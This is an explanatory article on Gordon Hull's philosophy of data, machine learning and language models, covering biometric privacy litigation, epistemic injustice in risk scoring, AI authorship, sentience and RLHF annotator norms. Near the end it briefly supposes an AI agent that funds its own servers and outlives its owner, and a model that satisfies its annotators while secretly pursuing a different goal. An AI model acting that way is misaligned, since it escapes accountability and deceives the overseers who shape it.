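*The Death of the Data Subject*, which appeared online in 2021 and in print in 2024, is about the "data subject", the person whom a set of personal data describes. Hull argues that companies want this person to exist for some legal purposes and not for others. Companies hold people to every term when they click "I agree", but when the same people sue over their data, companies deny that they have *standing*, the right to bring a case, which in federal court requires a concrete injury.

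His main example is the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which Illinois passed in 2008. It requires companies to get people's consent before collecting their fingerprints or face scans, and it lets individuals sue companies that don't. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), an amusement park had taken a boy's thumbprint for a season pass without the required notice or consent. The park argued that a technical violation injured nobody. The Illinois Supreme Court disagreed because the boy had lost control over his biometric data, the harm legislators wanted to prevent.

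Facebook faced a much larger claim over its photo-tagging system. The software scanned uploaded photographs, measured features such as the distance between the eyes, and compared the results with stored templates to suggest names. Illinois users sued because Facebook had never asked for their consent. The company replied that the users had suffered no concrete injury. It also argued that its software did not really recognize faces, because it had learned its own criteria and did not expressly depend on human facial features.

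Hull answers the second argument with a distinction that the legal scholars Mala Chatterjee and Jeanne Fromer took from the philosophy of mind. "Recognizing" a face can mean performing a function, such as matching the face to a name, or having a conscious experience. Until recently only people recognized faces, so there was no need to specify which sense a law used. Facebook's software obviously performed the function, so Facebook's argument could work only if BIPA referred to the experience. On that reading, the law would not cover any facial recognition software. Hull thinks the function is what counts when a law exists to protect people from what someone else does.

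In *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the users had standing and could sue as a class. After the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal, Facebook settled, eventually for $650 million.

Hull's argument also concerns terms of service, which often require users to take disputes to private arbitration individually. This makes small claims too expensive to pursue. In *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019), an employment case, the Supreme Court refused to read an ambiguous agreement as allowing class arbitration, although courts traditionally read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. Hull sees a double standard, because consumers accept arbitration with a click while a company has to agree to class proceedings unambiguously.

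The companies' two positions are less contradictory than Hull suggests, because someone can agree to a contract without suffering an injury. But his practical point still holds, because if companies win both arguments, their users have obligations but no remedy.

Federal courts have moved partly in the direction he feared. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists. The Supreme Court held that those whose files the agency had not shared with anyone else could not sue for damages over the flag. Hull also discusses *Dinerstein v. Google*, in which a patient sued over a hospital's transfer of medical records to Google. The trial court dismissed his claims but found that he had standing. In 2023 an appeals court held that he did not.

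BIPA has proved more durable. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a company violates the act every time it scans someone without consent, which exposed employers with fingerprint time clocks to very large damages. Legislators responded in August 2024 by limiting each person to one recovery for repeated scans of the same kind, but kept the right to sue. Facebook had already announced in late 2021 that it would shut down its face recognition system and delete the templates of more than a billion people. This record is a problem for Hull's view that suing over individual rights is a failing strategy, although few other privacy laws give people such a strong right to sue.

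His theory better fits the case against Clearview AI, which built a face-search tool for the police from billions of photographs copied from the internet. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so in 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gives the class a 23% stake in the company's value. People who had objected to Clearview's use of their faces therefore stand to gain if the company prospers.

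Hull would prefer to reduce the power of data companies directly. He mentions bans on certain uses of data, antitrust law and audits of algorithms, but does not endorse any particular policy. Viljoen argues in *Democratic Data* that the value of data comes largely from what it shows about how people relate to one another, which is another reason to look beyond individual control. One person's consent can therefore affect many others, as it did with Facebook's applications. Hull's 2022 article on internet architecture, "Infrastructure, Modulation, Portal", also shifts the focus from single users to the network. It compares several models of internet governance, including ones that treat the internet as a public resource, like a road, or as traffic to shape.

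In *Translating Privacy for Data Subjects*, Hull explains the mismatch more generally. Privacy law protects individuals by giving them rights, but current threats come from systems that sort people into statistical populations. His next major paper on data was about the knowledge such systems are said to produce.

### Bad proxies and missing concepts

"Dirty Data Labeled Dirt Cheap" (2023) applies the philosopher Miranda Fricker's concept of *epistemic injustice*, a wrong done to people as knowers, to machine learning. Fricker described two main forms. In *testimonial injustice*, prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves, as when a police officer doubts a witness because she is Black. In *hermeneutical injustice*, people lack the shared concepts to understand or communicate an experience. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*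 repeats Fricker's example of sexual harassment. Before that concept emerged in the 1970s, a woman whose boss harassed her might have had no better word for it than "flirting".

Hull argues that pretrial risk scoring commits testimonial injustice. After an arrest, a judge must decide whether to release the defendant before trial. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, notes that these hearings last two to five minutes and that judges consider how likely the defendant is to flee or be rearrested. Risk tools offer a quick estimate. The problem is the *target variable*, the outcome a system learns to predict. The court wants to know whether the defendant will commit a crime, but the data record only whether the police arrested people like him. According to Inquest, tools such as COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment estimate the likelihood of rearrest.

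Hull makes the same charge against "physiognomic" AI, which is supposed to infer a person's character or abilities from their face. Such a system might learn to predict "employability" from recruiters' ratings of past applicants. It would reproduce the recruiters' prejudices and present them as facts about new applicants.

Neither case is obviously *testimonial*, because a risk tool does not listen to anyone. The charge makes most sense when applied to the hearing as a whole. The defendant and the score are rival sources about what he will do, so a judge who overtrusts a bad score gives the defendant too little credence. But this depends on judges following the scores, and Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky found that they often overrode the tool's recommendations.

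Hull links hermeneutical injustice to classification systems such as facial recognition, which can only sort people into the categories their makers provide. A program that labels every face "male" or "female" cannot represent someone who is neither. Excavating AI describes how ImageNet, a widely used set of training images, labeled a child in sunglasses a "failure, loser, non-starter". Hull thinks such taxonomies perpetuate stereotypes almost regardless of how people derive them.

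A 2020 review of ImageNet by its maintainers gives Hull some support. They judged 1,593 of its 2,832 categories of people to be potentially offensive. Only 158 of the rest, they found, described something a picture could readily show, so most of the inoffensive categories were also unsuitable for labeling photographs.

Hull prefers this diagnosis to the more common one of procedural unfairness, in which a system treats groups inconsistently, for example by making errors at different rates. An example shows why. Suppose that 20% of the people in each of two neighborhoods will commit a crime, but the police catch half the offenders in the first and a quarter in the second. The rearrest rates will be 10% and 5%. A tool that predicts rearrest perfectly will rate the first neighborhood twice as dangerous, though its residents are no more likely to commit a crime. An audit that counts errors against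 the arrest records will find none. Hull had already described algorithmic fairness as a substantive question and not a procedural one in a note to his 2021 paper.

Fairness researchers can object that they already have a name for this problem and ways to work on it. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) use the term "target variable bias" for the gap between the outcome experts care about and its proxy in the data, and argue that existing statistical frameworks can describe it. Better measurement sometimes works very well. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a widely used health care algorithm underestimated how sick Black patients were because it predicted medical costs instead of illness. Changing the target removed most of the bias.

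This objection is strong wherever a better prediction target exists. Hospitals have records of illness, but nobody has a full record of undetected crimes, so a correction for biased policing has to assume how many there were. A system that claims to detect criminality in a face has no correct target. Hull's diagnosis is most useful in such cases, because the right response is to stop making the prediction.

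Others have since extended the idea of epistemic injustice in AI. Milano and Prunkl (2024), in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, point out that profiling shows each person something different, which isolates people and makes it hard for them to discover shared grievances. Miragoli (2024), in *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice*, agrees with Hull that the usual focus on discrimination is too narrow. Mollema (2025) classifies the forms of epistemic injustice in AI and adds "generative hermeneutical erasure", in which language models made in the West displace the concepts of other cultures. *Equity Bias* (2026) applies Fricker's two forms of epistemic injustice to AI design and rejects the assumption that cleaner data or stronger algorithms will solve the problem.

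Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, come closest to reconciling the two sides. They agree that epistemic injustice can persist in a system that passes standard fairness tests, but they think parts of it are measurable. They measure testimonial injustice as the difference between a speaker's reliability and the credibility she receives. If a system treats someone who is right 90% of the time as though she were right 60% of the time, her deficit is 0.3. They then use economists' inequality indices to examine how these deficits are distributed across a population and change over time.

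They acknowledge that a number cannot capture everything wrong with an injustice. Their method also needs an independent measure of how reliable people really are, and a court that had that measure for defendants would need a risk score much less.

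## The New APPS blog and language models, up to 2026

Much of Hull's writing on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language, appeared on the group blog New APPS (for art, politics, philosophy and science). The blog began in 2010 with early contributors including the philosophers John Protevi, Eric Schliesser and Catarina Dutilh Novaes. In *Beyond Leiter Reports* (Progressive Geographies, 2014), the Foucault scholar Stuart Elden recommended it as a "collaborative, and much more open" source of professional news than Brian Leiter's widely read blog. It is unclear when Hull joined, but by September 2017 he was linking to earlier posts on Marx and Foucault.

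New APPS appears to have run on Typepad, a blogging service that closed on September 30, 2025. TechRadar's *Long beloved Typepad blogging platform is shutting down for good* (2025) warned users that the company would permanently delete their blogs. Leiter also used Typepad. In Leiter Reports' *Blog service providers*, he asked readers where to move and settled on WordPress. It is unclear whether New APPS also moved. Foucault News, a site that collects work on Foucault, still carries extracts from many of Hull's posts.

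### Foucault and Marx

Hull uses the blog to try out ideas before he publishes them formally, as he did with Foucault and Marx. In *Foucault and Marx*, Hull (2017) pointed to a lecture in which Foucault credits three chapters of Marx's *Capital* with showing that there are many powers, not one, and that power produces things as well as forbidding them. Readers often treat the two as opponents because Foucault was scathing about Marxism. Hull was especially interested in what Marx called primitive accumulation, which drove peasants off the land and left them with only their labor to sell. Foucault can add to Marx's explanation of why these people needed wages by helping to explain how they became workers who turned up every day.

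Hull (2019), in *From Marx to Foucault, via Althusser*, took up Julien Pallotta's suggestion that Foucault's 1973 lectures were a response to the French Marxist Louis Althusser. Althusser had argued in 1970 that institutions such as schools and churches keep capitalism going by teaching people to accept their place. On Pallotta's reading, Foucault thought this left out a great deal, because employers need workers who save for illness and unemployment, and so also need ways to train people in thrift and good habits. Hull added a connection with a late Althusser essay that he believed nobody had discussed, and asked readers to send references.

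*Foucault, Marx and Prophecy* (Hull 2021) opens a series with the line "Foucault thinks Marxism is bossy." Foucault granted that people had found useful tools in Marxism, but only after tearing the theory apart. In Hull's words, those who insist on keeping it whole "get in the way of actually doing anything". Hull named the post after Marx's eleventh thesis on Feuerbach, which says that philosophers have only interpreted the world and the point is to change it. Foucault's charge was awkward for Marxists because he thought their theory was making change harder.

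Three months later, in *Foucault, Marx and Prophecy Part 3*, Hull (2021) discussed Foucault's argument with French Maoists who wanted popular tribunals. Foucault objected that a court with an impartial judge was a bourgeois institution, so revolutionaries who copied it would reproduce the power they meant to abolish. Hull linked this to Trotsky's attack on Soviet bureaucracy, but cautioned that he was offering notes, not a complete assessment.

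Hull (2022), in *How Foucault Got Rid of (Bossy) Marxism*, turned the notes into a historical argument. In the article, Foucault's target is the Communist party intellectual, who used a rigid, universal theory to tell other people what to do. Foucault thought this prevented work on problems he studied, such as the prison, although they were central to the development of capitalism. The first post makes Foucault sound hostile to large theories in general. The article attributes a narrower complaint to him, about how party intellectuals used one such theory. This is more plausible, because he borrowed from *Capital* himself. But Marxists can easily answer that complaint by saying that bossy officials discredit a party and not its theory.

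### Who answers for a text

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks some researchers were listing it as a coauthor. Hull (2023), in *Some Reasons to be Skeptical of AI Authorship, Part 1*, responded by drawing on Foucault's 1969 lecture "What Is an Author?". Foucault observed that plenty of writing has no author in the usual sense, such as a private letter, which has a signer, or a contract, which has a guarantor. He called the social role that assigns credit, ownership and blame for a text the *author function*. He thought texts began to have authors when authorities wanted someone to punish for them. Hull concludes that "author" is a political category, which people have used to decide who is accountable for a work.

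If so, writing well is not enough to make an LLM an author. Hull gives the example of a programmer at Microsoft, who writes the code but is probably not its author, because the work-for-hire rule in copyright law makes Microsoft the author. Microsoft is not conscious either, so a lack of consciousness cannot be what rules a chatbot out. The relevant difference is that people can pay, sue and fine Microsoft, while an LLM has no money to lose.

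Journals and courts have reasoned similarly. *Nature* announced in January 2023 that it would not accept an LLM as an author, because authors have to be accountable for their work. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court refused to let a computer scientist register a picture with his AI system as its author. The judges noted that copyright normally lasts for a term based on the author's life and can pass to the author's heirs, neither of which makes sense for a machine.

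David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology at Northern Illinois University, draws a different lesson from French theory. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel argued in 2023 that people debating ChatGPT assume that technology is just a tool and that humans fully control the language they use. Gunkel's *Does Writing have a Future?* (2025) examines a larger assumption called *logocentrism*, which treats speech as the direct expression of thought and writing as an artificial substitute for speech. Plato's Socrates complained that written words seem intelligent but only repeat themselves when questioned. For Gunkel, people therefore already understood writing as a kind of artificial intelligence. LLMs challenge logocentrism by producing text with no speaker behind it, and he thinks writing has a future only if we rethink what it is. Inframethodology's *ChatGPT Can't Write*, a reply to Coeckelbergh and Gunkel,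 denies that the program writes at all.

Hull's argument does not depend on who wins that dispute. Even if no writer ever fully controlled a text, someone still has to answer for it when it is false. When a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up, he did not have to decide whether ChatGPT was a writer.

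A harder problem is that the author function picks out one person or company when many have contributed. Uebel and Hamamra (2026), in *Authorship After Generative AI*, argue that creativity has always depended on archives, infrastructure and labor that the figure of the solitary author hides, and they pair this with a "relational" idea of responsibility. Gretzky and Dishon (2025), in *Algorithmic-authors in academia*, used 25 interviews to study how academic groups negotiate the role of LLMs in scholarly work. Their study treats authorship as something people settle among themselves, as Foucault did. The idea of shared responsibility describes more accurately how texts are produced, but it can leave nobody responsible for checking a citation.

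### Sentience as a political problem

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, largely because of what it had told him. Hull (2023), in *Unlearning Descartes*, calls the approach behind such claims "Cartesian". This approach treats consciousness, sentience and personhood as nearly the same thing, and language as evidence of consciousness. Descartes wrote in 1637 that a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. LLMs can now answer in this way, so anyone who accepts Descartes's test has to credit them with minds or find another test.

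Hull proposes a "Hobbesian" approach instead. He sets aside whether a system is sentient and asks what follows from calling it sentient, and whether governments should regulate systems that behave as if they were. He gives two reasons not to treat AI systems as conscious. People who see a system as the source of its own behavior tend to overlook the competing interests behind it, at the expense of the most vulnerable people involved. They also find it harder to hold anyone accountable for what the system does.

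A Canadian case soon illustrated the second reason. Air Canada's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about discounts for bereaved travelers. When he asked for the discount, the airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected that argument in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay.

*Leviathan* supports a good deal of Hull's approach. In its introduction, Hobbes compares the heart to a spring and asks why we may not say that machines have "an artificial life". In chapter 16 he defines a person by whose words and actions we take them to represent, without mentioning inner experience. Even a bridge or a hospital can be a person in this sense if someone has authority to act for it. But Hobbes says inanimate things cannot be *authors*, so the authority must come from their owners or governors. If this applied to AI, someone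 could act on a machine's behalf while its owner remained responsible. Hull's concern for vulnerable people draws much less on Hobbes and is closer to Hull's own paper on machine learning from the same year.

Many philosophers would reply that moral status depends on the facts, whatever the political consequences. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, note that more and more scientists think insects could be sentient, and that AI systems could soon become so. If sentience is central to moral standing, mistakes about it could be very serious. The history of how people have treated animals shows the danger in Hull's approach. Some of Descartes's followers thought that a dog's cries were only mechanical noises. If they had asked only how treating dogs as sentient would affect people, they would have counted the many inconveniences to farmers and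 anatomists but not the dogs' pain.

Hull can answer that nobody knows how to settle the facts about AI and that regulators cannot wait. This is a good reason not to make regulation depend on proof of sentience, but it does not justify ignoring the possibility that AI is sentient. Jonathan Birch, whose book *The Edge of Sentience* Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong review, proposes precautions proportionate to the risk, based on the available evidence. This approach also lets regulators act now, while still taking the facts into account.

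Hull's point about accountability also has an exception. Someone could build an AI agent that raises money, pays for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it harms somebody, there may be nobody left to sue. Maritime law has long dealt with absent shipowners by letting people bring claims against the ship itself, and legislators could treat such an agent similarly. They would be following Hull's method, since they could do this without deciding whether the agent is conscious. But they would reach the opposite result, making the agent a legal person so that someone it harmed could recover damages.

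### Annotators and their norms

Hull's *LLM, Inc* (2024) continues a series of posts on what he calls "implicit normativity" in language models, roughly the unstated standards for good and bad answers that the models contain. He is especially interested in models trained with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In RLHF, paid annotators rank several answers to the same prompt by preference. The developer uses their combined rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which can score any answer, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. RLHF is useful for qualities that people recognize easily but struggle to define, such as tact, so it tends to leave the standard unstated.

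Even combining the rankings can involve a judgment. In the usual method, the odds that raters prefer one answer to another depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores. If raters prefer answer A to answer B by two to one, A's score should be higher by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. Suppose three annotators rank three answers, from best to worst, as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so the best-fitting reward model gives all three the same score, although none of the annotators thinks they are equally good.

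Evidence from how models have been trained supports Hull's claim. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, reported that about 40 contractors did the labeling and agreed with each other roughly 73% of the time. The researchers acknowledged that they had aligned the model with the preferences of these contractors and with their own, since they wrote the instructions, rather than with human values in general. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers to survey questions with those of the American public. They found that OpenAI's models tuned with human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, well-educated people with high incomes.

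However, RLHF is only one source of these norms. Models absorb many of them earlier, from their original training text. Developers have also started to write norms down. Since 2024, OpenAI has published a specification of how its models should behave, and Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In some training methods, an AI system replaces the human annotators and judges answers against written principles. For mathematics and code, developers often reward answers that a program can check. Hull's claim is now strongest for matters such as tone, because a person or a model must still decide what an instruction to be respectful requires.

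### Iterability and intention

Hull had written about Derrida since his first article in 1997, and here he uses Derrida's work to connect these norms to a general feature of language. Derrida called this feature *iterability*, meaning that a sign must be repeatable and intelligible to other people in other contexts to count as language.

The American philosopher John Searle attacked Derrida's account in 1977. He argued that writing does not require anyone's absence, since a man who makes a shopping list for himself is both its writer and its reader. Derrida replied that the man writes the list because he may not have the items in mind when he gets to the store. The list is useful only if it can be read without the thoughts that went into it, so a stranger who found it could buy the same groceries.

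Searle and Derrida were arguing about J. L. Austin, a British philosopher who studied how people do things with words, such as making a promise or a bet. Austin set aside promises made by actors on stage as "parasitic" on serious ones. Searle defended this as a sensible way to begin a theory. Derrida thought it hid an important similarity. An actor can imitate a promise only because promising follows a repeatable formula, and a serious promise needs that formula too. Derrida accepted that speakers have intentions but denied that these fully control what their words do.

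Hull notes that Derrida considered himself close to Austin and objected only where Austin relied on the assumptions of traditional metaphysics. Hull takes these to be assumptions about subjectivity and representation, which Foucault was also criticizing in the 1960s. Hull argues that LLMs depend on iterability. They learn from sentences cut off from the people who wrote them, and they can reuse the words in new answers only because the words still make sense there. Gunkel (2026), in *The Differance Engine*, also reads LLMs through Derrida, using *différance*, Derrida's term for how words get their meaning from their differences from other words.

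Iterability helps explain how people can understand text that nobody meant. Air Canada's passenger understood the chatbot, and the airline had to pay him. But iterability does not show that a model itself promises or asserts anything. Searle argued in 1980 that a program could manipulate symbols correctly without understanding them, and Derrida's argument does not refute this. Hull's views on authorship do not depend on refuting Searle, because the airline can be responsible for the words whether or not the chatbot understood them.

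Derrida's criticism of Austin also applies to the annotators. Austin decided which uses of language to treat as normal, and Derrida thought such decisions were never purely descriptive. An annotator who prefers one answer to another also helps decide what counts as normal, and the model may reproduce that preference in its answers to millions of users.

D'Amato, of Copenhagen Business School, gives a different Foucauldian account of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. He describes alignment as a contest within a disciplinary setting and wants to distribute the ethical burden more equally among everyone involved, including the AI. Giving the AI a share conflicts with *Unlearning Descartes*, since a company could use that share to reduce its own.

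Hull's work on language models is hard to trace after early 2024, partly because of uncertainty about New APPS. He does not appear to have published anything, including in 2025 and 2026, on catastrophic risk from AI or on people losing control of it. His arguments mostly concern systems with identifiable owners and the norms those owners train into them. A model that learned to satisfy its annotators while pursuing a different goal would pose another problem, because studying the annotators' norms would not reveal how it would behave.
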